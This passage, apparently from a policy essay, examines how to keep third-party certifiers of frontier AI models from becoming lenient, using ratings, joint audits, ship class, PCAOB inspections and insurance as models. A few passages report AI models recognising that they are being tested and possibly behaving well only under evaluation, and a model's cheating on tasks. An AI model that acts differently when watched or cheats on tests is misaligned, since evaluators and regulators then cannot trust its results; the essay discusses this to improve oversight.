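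Former lab employees often bring shares with them. If someone holds $5 million of a lab's stock and a bad report lowers its price by 1%, the report costs that person $50,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would apply this rule only to lead auditors and let others take part if they disclose their shares, partly because most frontier labs have been private companies, whose shares are hard to sell quickly.

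Waiting periods between jobs do not cover family ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Disclosing such ties and withdrawing from the affected case would address them better than any general limit on job moves.

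When an employee leaves for a job that the ban allows, a certifier can recheck that person's recent work. American rating agencies must review the previous year's work when an analyst joins a company whose rating that analyst worked on. This check depends on knowing where people went. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for collecting information about departing examiners' next jobs, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020), so the FDIC could not reliably tell whose work to recheck.

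## Dual certification and repeat checks

A certifier that rechecks a departed employee's files is still checking its own work. Regulators can get an outside check by requiring a second certifier to assess the same thing, or by having someone else repeat a sample of the first certifier's tests.

A second certifier protects relying parties only if both certifiers must pass the product. If the client can hire two and show only the better result, two certifiers are worse than one. Suppose each misses a serious fault 20% of the time and their errors are independent. If both must pass the product, the fault gets through 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the client needs only one pass, it gets through 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

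Certifiers who use the same tests will tend to miss the same faults. If each certifier misses 20% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 4% when their errors are independent and 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

| Chance of a false pass | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20% | 20% | 20% |
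| Two certifiers, both must pass | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Two certifiers, client shows the better result | 36% | 28% | 20% |

Requiring two passes also holds back more sound products. If each certifier wrongly fails a sound product 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of sound products will fail at least once. Clients will therefore press for a way to overrule the stricter certifier, sometimes with good reason.

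A second certifier can also deter deliberate leniency. In the base example with a flat fee, leniency is profitable when the chance of exposure, *q*, is 5%, because the certifier risks an expected loss of $7.5 million to protect $10 million of future business. If a second certifier catches half of the false passes that would have stayed hidden, *q* rises to 52.5% (5% plus half of the other 95%) and the expected loss rises to about $79 million. This assumes the second certifier reports what it finds.

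### Two ratings and a tiebreaker

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) first required issuers of structured products, such as mortgage securities, to hire two rating agencies. Under the text published by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, the two must work independently and can't own shares in each other or have board members in common. But the issuer still chooses both, and the article has no rule for which rating counts if they disagree.

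Certifiers with separate owners can still make the same errors. Many of the mortgage securities that collapsed after 2007 had AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P, whose models relied on similar data.

A companion rule encourages issuers to hire smaller agencies. Under the British version, Better Regulation's *Article 8d Use of multiple credit rating agencies*, an issuer that plans to hire two agencies must consider one with no more than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't appoint one. This may help new agencies grow, but a small agency that needs business could also be the more lenient of the two.

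The rule for handling disagreement between two ratings can matter as much as having two. In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) studied large American corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008. Nearly all had ratings from Moody's and S&P, and some issuers added one from Fitch. Under the usual rules for institutional investors, the lower of two ratings counted, or the middle of three.

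Suppose Moody's rates a bond investment grade and S&P rates it junk. The bond counts as junk. If the issuer then hires Fitch, and Fitch rates the bond investment grade, it becomes investment grade. If Fitch also rates it junk, the bond stays junk and the issuer has lost only Fitch's fee. About a quarter of the added Fitch ratings improved a bond's regulatory classification, and under these rules none could worsen it.

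Where Fitch broke a tie at that line, interest rates were about 0.4 percentage points lower with a favourable rating than with an unfavourable one, a difference of $2 million a year on a $500 million bond. Elsewhere on the scale, new Fitch ratings had no clear effect on what investors charged, which suggests investors learned little from them. Fitch's ratings also predicted default less accurately than the other two, and were especially optimistic for bonds near the line. Bongaerts and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence of shopping, because issuers chose when to hire Fitch and may have known their bonds deserved better.

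Letting the client hire a third certifier to break a tie would undo much of the benefit of dual certification. If two certifiers each wrongly pass a bad product 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both pass it 4% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time. A third certifier with the same independent error rate would pass the product in a fifth of those disagreements, raising the total rate of false passes from 4% to 10.4%. A regulator should therefore treat a split decision as a failure, or choose the tiebreaker itself.

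### Joint audits in France

Since 1966, France has required listed companies to have two auditors, who sign a single report. According to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a paper by the country's audit regulator, H3C, both firms study the company and assess the risks, then divide the detailed work and review each other's files. If they disagree, the report must say so. The regulator presumes that the division is balanced if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70%.

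The 4% figure doesn't apply to joint audits, because only one firm examines most items directly and the other reads the first firm's notes. The benefit depends on how carefully each firm reads the other's notes, and each may hope the other will do the hard work. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, show in a theoretical model that this free-riding can make a joint audit by one large and one small firm worse than an audit by a single firm.

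Splitting the work evenly doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, describes a study in which audits were worse when the two firms shared the work more evenly, perhaps because of free-riding and poor coordination. It also describes an experiment in which Dutch auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who expected a colleague in their own firm to review their work were more sceptical than those in a joint audit. The experimenters suggested that auditors feel less responsible when two firms share the blame.

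The leniency rule gives a similar result. If two certifiers split a $2 million yearly fee, each stands to lose $5 million of future business instead of $10 million, and leniency is profitable only when *q* is below 3.3%. If they also split the loss on exposure, the threshold returns to 6.7%. French law partly avoids this problem by letting a victim claim full compensation from either auditor if both are at fault, although the auditor that pays can recover a share from the other.

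Most of the studies that Dijkgraaf and colleagues reviewed found that joint audits did not improve quality. Many measured quality by abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that its cash flows and ordinary business don't explain. Large abnormal accruals can indicate that managers have manipulated the accounts. Danish companies' abnormal accruals showed no link with joint audits in the years before and after Denmark abolished its joint audit requirement in 2005. A study of Swedish companies that volunteered for joint audits did link them to higher quality, but careful companies may be more likely to volunteer.

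More recent studies disagree about whether joint audits are better. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) compared French companies with others in Europe and found that joint audits cost more but reduced audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are seriously wrong. Joint audits also did better when the study measured quality by auditors' readiness to warn that a company might fail. Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues found no such advantage among the largest listed companies. French companies were, if anything, more likely to report profits that only just beat a benchmark, another possible sign of manipulation.

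Comparisons between countries can't settle whether a second auditor improves audits, because French auditors also serve six-year terms. H3C says a longer term makes auditors more independent, since a client can't dismiss them for raising concerns. Better French audits could therefore result from job security instead of the second auditor. However, accruals are a poor test of whether two auditors catch a rare, large fraud. H3C names Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud as companies where having two auditors helped uncover problems. But H3C supports the system, and a few successes don't show how many frauds both auditors missed.

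The extra cost of a second auditor is easier to establish. Published research estimates it at 5% to 20%, H3C cites estimates of 10% to 30%, and some clients told Dijkgraaf and colleagues it was 30% to 40%. After Denmark stopped requiring two auditors, 95% of clients chose a single auditor.

Denmark's experience also shows how a client can weaken the second check. The law didn't regulate how the two firms divided the work, and in more than half of the audits in one survey, one firm received over 80% of the fees. Critics also worried that managers would play one auditor off against the other. A client that chooses both firms can also pick two friendly ones. Choosing the firms by lottery would make that unlikely.

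### Ships with two certificates

Some ships hold certificates from two classification societies. The Polish Register of Shipping's *Transfer of Class and Adding, Assigning, Maintaining or Withdrawing Double or Dual* (2025) distinguishes two such arrangements. In "double class", each society does every survey as if it were the only society, so the ship gets two full inspections. In "dual class", the societies divide the work under a written agreement, much as French auditors do, and each checks that the other has done its share.

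The rules for leaving double class would be useful for AI. If society A orders a repair and society B does not, the owner can drop A, but B's certificate then depends on the owner finishing the repair by A's deadline. On older ships, A must clear overdue repairs itself, as in an ordinary transfer of class. B must suspend its certificate if the overdue work isn't done at the first port where surveyors can deal with it.

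A shipowner therefore can't escape a strict classification society by keeping only the lenient one's certificate. A similar rule for AI would require a lab's remaining certifier to enforce any unresolved findings of the certifier the lab dismissed. Otherwise, a lab with two certifiers could avoid fixing a problem by dismissing the one that found it.

### A second opinion on medical devices

The EU uses a narrower second check for some high-risk medical devices, including many of the riskiest implants. A notified body first assesses the manufacturer's clinical evidence, then sends its report to a panel of independent experts. The panel has 21 days to decide whether the case needs an opinion, for example because the device is new in a way that could greatly affect patients. If so, the panel must give its opinion within 60 days of receiving the file.

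The manufacturer doesn't choose the panel, and the panel doesn't depend on the manufacturer for future business. But the panel's opinion is only advisory, so the notified body can still issue the certificate if it explains why it disagreed.

The panel also doesn't test devices; it only reads documents. It might notice that a notified body had accepted a weak clinical trial, but it would probably not have caught PIP, whose file falsely listed the approved gel. The panel and the notified body would have read the same false description, so their errors would have been almost perfectly correlated.

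### Repeating all of the work or some of it

Back-checks can deter leniency at a fraction of the cost of full duplication. Suppose someone repeats one assessment in ten, chosen at random, and catches half of the false passes among them. In the base example, this raises *q* from 5% to 9.75%, which is enough to make leniency unprofitable.

Infrequent back-checks deter leniency only if failing one is expensive for the certifier. If a failed check costs it $20 million, say through a suspension, and it loses $150 million only in a public scandal, the expected cost of leniency is about $8.5 million, which is less than the $10 million of business that leniency protects. A regulator that wants to do few checks must therefore be willing to impose severe penalties.

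Back-checks are much less effective against honest mistakes, because most assessments are never rechecked. If one certifier misses 20% of serious faults, the same back-checks would reduce that share only to 19%, while a second certifier on every assessment would reduce it to between 4% and 12%. The checkers in Gujarat mostly needed to stop auditors from inventing figures, but even an honest certifier of AI systems may not know how to find a fault.

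There are also too few frontier models to leave nine out of ten unchecked. It would be better to repeat part of every assessment. Suppose an assessment has 50 tests and the certifier has misreported five. Repeating ten at random gives a 69% chance of finding at least one misreported test. If the certifier has misreported only one, the chance falls to 20%, and that one may be the test that decides whether the model is too dangerous to release. The checker should therefore always repeat the decisive tests and choose the rest at random.

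The Frontier Model Forum recommends similar repeat checks, but without a random sample. It says assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A random sample is still useful because a certifier that knows which tests will be repeated can be careless with the others.

### Which parts of an AI assessment can be repeated

| Part of the assessment | Cost of repeating it | What a repeat is likely to catch |
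|---|---|---|
| Scoring saved records of what the model did | Low | Generous or mistaken scoring |
| Running automated tests again | Low to moderate, mainly computing | Invented results and software errors |
| Reviewing documents and the argument for safety | Moderate, mainly expert time | Weak reasoning and missing evidence |
| Attacking the model's safeguards | High | Weaknesses that the first team didn't think of |
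| Trials of whether a model helps people with dangerous work | Very high | Chance results and poor trial design |

Repeating even the inexpensive parts of a certification requires the lab's cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum says a repeat may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Labs may also refuse to share techniques or equipment that would expose trade secrets. A law could require the lab to keep a copy of the tested version and the certifier to keep its test records, so that neither could later claim a repeat was impossible.

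The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 30% of the time, two honest evaluators who each try it 100 times could easily get results 10 percentage points apart. A back-check of a chimney has some random error too. An AI regulator would need to agree on how large a difference to allow before accusing anyone of misreporting. Rescoring saved records avoids this problem because both evaluators score the same attempts.

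How evaluators score a test can affect the result more than chance does. METR published two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that differed by a factor of more than twenty because one counted cheating as failure and the other counted it as success. Two evaluators could therefore get very different figures from the same records without either being lenient or dishonest.

Repeating a test can't show whether it measures the right thing. If a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon, a second evaluator who gives the same quiz will get the same misleading result. The Frontier Model Forum says that agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence. A second certifier should repeat some tests to catch false reports and design others to catch blind spots that honest evaluators share.

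### When evaluators depend on the same lab

Two certifiers can also make the same error if the lab withholds the same evidence from both. Suppose a certifier misses 20% of serious faults, and half of those misses happen because the lab withheld evidence. A second certifier with the same access will miss the withheld faults too. If their other errors are independent, together they miss about 11% of serious faults, rather than the 4% they would miss if all their errors were independent. One certifier with full access would also miss about 11%, so the regulator could get the same protection by improving access, without hiring a second certifier.

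Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the lab tells them, so two reports may look like independent confirmation when both repeat the lab's account. This is a reason to raise the level of assurance before adding certifiers.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. This would cover more risks, but it divides the work, as dual class does for ships. If a biology group tests for weapons risks and another group tests for deception, each risk is still examined only once.

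Two assessments of the same model can differ for reasons other than leniency. OpenAI and Epoch, for example, reported very different FrontierMath scores for o3, but they had tested different versions of the model. A useful second assessment would have tested the same version under both sets of conditions.

METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, while Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model often remarked that it might be in a test. A regulator that counted only completed assessments would have seen just METR's review. If a rule requires two passes, an evaluator's refusal to give an opinion must count as a missing pass. Otherwise, labs will benefit from giving the second evaluator too little time.

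Other evaluators would face the same difficulty as Apollo. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could mislead several teams, even if they work independently and use different questions. Evidence from the model's ordinary use inside the lab would be a better second check than another artificial test.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions in a test of whether models make things up. A rival has the skills to find faults, and it benefits if the public hears of them, as Egan-Jones did when it competed with S&P. But two labs that expect to test each other again may both be lenient, so a rival shouldn't be the only second assessor.

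### A government institute as the second assessor

A government institute could do the repeat checks without competing for the labs' fees. It could use classified weapons information that a private certifier or the lab may not be allowed to see. Because it would repeat only part of each assessment, it would need fewer staff than a public evaluator that did each assessment in full.

The British and American institutes have the expertise to do some of this now, but their access to unreleased models has depended on voluntary agreements. An institute that a lab can exclude has the same problem as METR, no matter who pays its staff. The extra assessments the government could order under the FRONTIER Act would be a stronger basis for this work if the assessors had a right to see the same model and records.

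CAISI's duty to guard American companies against foreign regulation could still make it reluctant to contradict a favourable report on an American lab. The British institute has less reason to protect American labs, although its government may want their investment. The two could repeat some of the same tests, using different methods where they can, and publish any disagreement. Neither should have to start from the private certifier's summary, because a second assessor is most useful when it looks at evidence the first one didn't choose.

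## Supervision, liability and insurance for certifiers

Repeat checks need to be backed by penalties, which supervisors and courts can impose. Insurers could also change certifiers' incentives by choosing and paying them in place of the labs, because an insurer has to pay for the accidents that a false pass allows.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

An accreditor usually supervises certifiers by examining a sample of their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the firms that audit American listed companies. It inspects firms annually if they regularly audit more than 100 companies, and about once every three years otherwise. Listed companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

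Inspectors mostly pick audits with a high risk of serious error, and pick the rest at random. The firm can't influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. Inspectors read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then send a written comment, which the firm can answer. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

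This test keeps inspections manageable because inspectors don't have to prove that a company's accounts were wrong. They often couldn't, since they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, as PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains. An AI supervisor could likewise check whether a certifier had enough evidence to pass a model, without testing the model itself. But if the lab had hidden an incident from the certifier, the supervisor wouldn't find it in the certifier's file either.

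The board can also use publicity as a penalty. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. The board announced one such publication in March (PCAOB, 2026). Inspectors can refer worse cases to the board's enforcement staff.

### Whether inspections make auditors stricter

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects every American firm that audits listed companies, so researchers have no uninspected American firms for comparison. But some foreign governments have barred the board from inspecting local auditors, even those whose clients list shares in the United States and report to the SEC. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares the foreign auditors of such companies that the board could inspect with those it could not.

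The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so auditors in the countries that refused access had probably not been worse all along. The effect appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator.

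Governments did not bar inspectors at random, and those countries may have changed in other ways over the same years. Still, the result suggests that supervision can reduce auditors' leniency even when clients choose and pay them, as clients did in both groups.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox found that auditors whose work inspectors had criticised went on to fail more clients' internal controls, and that those clients deserved to fail. This suggests that more warnings are not just a sign that inspected auditors have become timid. Audit fees also rose. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) links more frequent inspection to more rigorous decisions, as expected if auditors respond to *q*, the chance of exposure.

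### Doubts about the board in 2026

In August 2026 the board reported that its 2025 inspections had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits examined at the four largest firms, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

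George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, suspects that the board has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%, and that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from the actual rate. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, once worked at EY. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret.

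Some evidence favors the firms. Their combined rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less unusual than the recent trend implies. Inspectors also still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they evidently haven't stopped finding problems. But a supervisor that was lenient only with the biggest firms would produce the same pattern.

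The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, CFO Dive reports. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its penalties on auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*).

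The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits, which could let the board inspect more of them. That might work well if firms report honestly. But a firm that knew its assessments guided the inspectors would have a reason to describe its weakest audits as sound, so the board would need to keep choosing some audits at random.

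These changes suggest that a supervisor can become less strict when the people who appoint its members and set its budget want it to, though they don't establish that anyone has captured the board. A supervisor of AI certifiers would be better protected if a new administration couldn't easily replace its members and a formula set its budget.

### Why a government that can supervise might not assess

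Governments turn to private AI certifiers largely because they lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. But as Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a supervisor needs much of the same expertise to tell whether a certifier was too lenient. The supervisor also needs enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both would have much less reason to use private certifiers.

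The usual reply is that a supervisor needs fewer people than the certifiers do, because it checks only a sample of their work. Suppose six labs each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes ten specialists ten weeks. The certifiers would need about 26 full-time specialists to do those 1,200 person-weeks of work. A supervisor that repeated a fifth of every assessment would need about five. Those five could also work more slowly, because a supervisor can finish its checks after a model is released, while a certifier may have only weeks beforehand.

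This answers the objection about numbers but not the one about skill. The five would have to know enough about biology, cyberattacks and deception to contradict the certifier's specialists, and a government may struggle to hire even five such people at civil-service salaries.

Some supervision requires less technical skill. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. An official can check whether an IVO ran the tests it promised without being able to design them. The government would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, which is much harder to judge. The U.S. House bill provides for expert panels to advise on such decisions.

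Weil is therefore right that governments still need their own experts when they use private certifiers. But a government with five good specialists could supervise those certifiers reasonably well, even though it could not assess every lab itself.

### Who can sue a certifier

A client can usually sue a certifier for careless work because the two have a contract, but a lab that wanted an easy pass has little reason to sue. The contract may also cap damages. OpenAI's standard terms limit what a business customer can recover to the amount it paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. A certifier could ask a lab for a similar cap.

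A lab could go further and promise to reimburse the certifier for damages the certifier owes to others. That would remove much of *V*, the certifier's loss on exposure. Lawmakers should forbid such promises, much as the EU bars ship classification societies from passing on their fines.

Relying parties have no contract with the certifier, and courts have long hesitated to let them sue for careless work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on the audited accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for carelessness, though the lender could still sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Britain's House of Lords also protected auditors in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), in which an investor had relied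 on a company's audited accounts when buying its shares. Many American states now allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on its work.

Courts tend to be more sympathetic when someone suffers a physical injury. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that she said the magazine's seal of approval had persuaded her to buy. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have seen the lab's certificate, so they would need a different argument, such as that the certifier's carelessness had put them in greater danger.

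The result might also depend on the country where they sued. French courts made RINA and TÜV Rheinland pay people who had never hired them, while Spain lost its American case against ABS. A legislature could settle this by listing who may sue. The FRONTIER Act would instead block nearly all claims against IVOs over catastrophic harm.

### When liability drives certifiers away

The threat of lawsuits also affects honest certifiers. Suppose a certifier is offered $2 million for an assessment and thinks there is a 2% chance that it will overlook a fault and have to pay $150 million in damages. Its expected loss is $3 million, more than the fee. It could refuse the work, charge far more, or add so many reservations to its report that nobody can use it.

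In July 2010, the Dodd–Frank Act made it easier to sue rating agencies over ratings that appeared in a bond's official offering documents, so the agencies stopped letting issuers include them. SEC rules required some issuers of asset-backed bonds to disclose the bonds' ratings in those documents, and new sales of those bonds stalled. SEC staff quickly waived the requirement, at first for six months and then indefinitely. A government that required labs to hold certificates, and had only two or three certifiers, would face the same pressure to waive its requirement if those certifiers refused to issue certificates over new liability.

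Liability can also be too weak. If a certifier and its insurer can pay only $30 million between them, and damages are all the certifier stands to lose, *V* is $30 million instead of $150 million. With $10 million of future business at stake, leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 33%.

A law could deal with both problems by requiring certifiers to carry a set amount of insurance and capping damages for ordinary carelessness at that amount. Honest firms could then plan for the cost of their mistakes. The cap should not apply to a certifier that knowingly gives a lab a false pass, so that such a firm would risk everything it owns.

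### Losing a licence

A regulator can revoke a certifier's licence without waiting for a victim to sue, and the certifier then loses all its clients at once. But the threat of revocation is less credible when there are few certifiers. Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large accounting firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial in return for $456 million and reforms, apparently partly because they feared being left with three firms.

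A regulator with only two certifiers for biological risks would hesitate to close one of them. It could more credibly threaten to ban the people responsible, stop the firm from taking new clients for a year, or charge the firm for having someone else repeat its recent work.

The FRONTIER Act's plan to revoke licences when certified models fail also has the problem that catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about a certifier. Suppose a careful certifier leaves each lab with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless one leaves each with a 1% chance. If each certifies six labs for five years, the careful one has a 97% chance of a clean record and the careless one 74%. If a certifier is equally likely to be either kind, a clean record raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 57%.

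When harms are common, a difference in quality between certifiers soon becomes obvious. If two certifiers have 1,000 clients each, and 2% of the first's clients and 4% of the second's have an accident each year, the first will see about 20 accidents and the second about 40. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between two equally good certifiers with similar clients.

Under the bill, the government could revoke a certifier's licence without waiting for a catastrophe if it found that a certified lab's safeguards were inadequate. But someone would have to test those safeguards, so the threat to *V* would still depend on good supervision.

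### Letting insurers choose the assessor

Weil proposes instead that certifiers work for someone who loses money when they are wrong. Labs would have to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the lab itself or hire specialists to do it, then set a premium and require the lab to fix problems as a condition of cover. An insurer that underestimated the danger would pay more in claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the lab to a cheaper insurer.

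Suppose a policy covers $300 million of harm, and a security flaw raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. The flaw adds $6 million a year to the insurer's expected losses, so the insurer would pay $2 million for an assessment that found it. An assessor that wanted more work from this insurer would have a strong reason to be accurate.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on many electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want a mark they can trust. That isn't true of a frontier model, which could harm people who have never used it.

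Car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they protect people, including pedestrians. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers save money when cars hit fewer people. The institute can buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer, whereas an AI assessor needs the lab's permission to test an unreleased model. But if the law required labs to carry liability insurance, an insurer could refuse to cover a lab that withheld access from assessors. This would give assessors much more bargaining power than METR or Apollo has now.

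Fires and car crashes are common enough for insurers to learn which tests predict losses. Where losses are rare, insurers can misjudge risk as badly as anyone. Before 2008, the bond insurers MBIA and Ambac guaranteed collateralized debt obligations, and the insurance group AIG sold similar protection. They relied on much the same optimistic assumptions as the rating agencies, even though they would have to pay if those assumptions were wrong. Ambac went bankrupt in 2010, and AIG needed a government rescue.

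For several years, a more cautious insurer would just have looked expensive. A lab looking for cheap cover could also end up with the insurer that most underestimated the risk. Weil accepts that bearing losses doesn't guarantee good judgement, and wants rules that require insurers to hold enough capital and labs to bear part of each loss.

### Losses that insurers avoid or can't pay

Many insurers want less exposure to AI. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS. Specialist policies are available but rarely cover more than $25 million to $50 million. Labs also struggle to get enough cover. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

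Insurers are retreating partly because they can't see how their clients use AI or whether those clients' safeguards work. CSIS therefore wants governments to license IVOs, whose findings would help insurers set prices. Weil wants insurers to make the assessments trustworthy, but CSIS thinks insurers won't offer much cover until the assessments are trustworthy. Both may be right, in which case governments would probably have to improve the assessments first.

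Insurers also worry about many clients having the same accident at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their accidents are unrelated, total yearly claims will average $10 million and almost never exceed $20 million. If they all use the same model and a single fault would hit all of them, the average is unchanged, but there is a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion bill.

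A law can require labs to buy insurance, but insurers may refuse to sell it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts how insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, then limited terrorism cover or stopped offering it until the government intervened. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market.

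Trout suggests that labs could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the other labs to be careful, and no single lab would control the board. But half a dozen labs could agree to hold one another to lax standards, and this would be harder to prevent if they also owned the assessor. Trout is rightly more critical of a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company, because it has too little independence to act as a check.

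The worst losses are too large for any of these arrangements to cover. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a fault created a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year. An insurer whose policy capped payouts at $300 million would expect to lose only $300,000 a year from the fault, so it would not spend $2 million on an assessment to find it.

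Weil concedes that for extreme risks, insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor", and premiums would barely reflect the danger. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the extreme risks. The government would still need its own experts for the risks that matter most, although one attraction of the insurance plan was that officials wouldn't have to judge which models are safe.

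Weil also argues that precautions against small losses and catastrophes overlap, because better security and containment prevent both. This seems right for security and containment, but it is less convincing for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, since insurers would see few small claims from which to learn of the danger.

Trout is more optimistic about rare risks. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Their estimate is impressive, but reactors operate for decades with fairly stable designs, while labs replace their models every few months. Nuclear insurers also worked alongside a public regulator.

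### Reports, records and people who speak up

An insurer can sometimes save more money by hiding a fault than by fixing it. Trout describes how lawyers hired by cyber insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. Disclosure rules make faults harder to hide and make it more likely that someone will notice a false pass.

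The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits listed companies, but it refers to the companies by letters, such as "Issuer A". Investors can learn that a firm did some bad audits, but not which companies' audits were bad. An AI supervisor could not hide labs' identities this way, because readers could easily work out which of six labs "Lab A" was. It should name the lab and remove only the details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

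Records of what happens after certification would also help. CSIS wants the standards agency NIST to build a database of AI incidents, modelled on an aviation reporting system. If each entry also named the certifier, a regulator could compare certifiers by their clients' later problems, as the Paris MoU does with ship certifiers. The database should include near misses, because they will be far more common than catastrophes. Reporting them would have to be mandatory, or the most secretive labs would appear to be the safest.

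Rules like California's ban on retaliating against auditors' employees who report wrongdoing should also raise *q*. Suppose ten employees know about a false pass, each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, and the false pass has a 5% chance of coming out some other way. Then *q*, the total chance of exposure, is about 14%. If legal protection raised each employee's chance of reporting to 5%, *q* would rise to 43%. Colleagues influence one another, so the effect would probably be smaller, but it would still be large for such an inexpensive measure. The law should also override any confidentiality agreement that prevents an evaluator from telling the supervisor what it found.

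### Common harms and rare catastrophes

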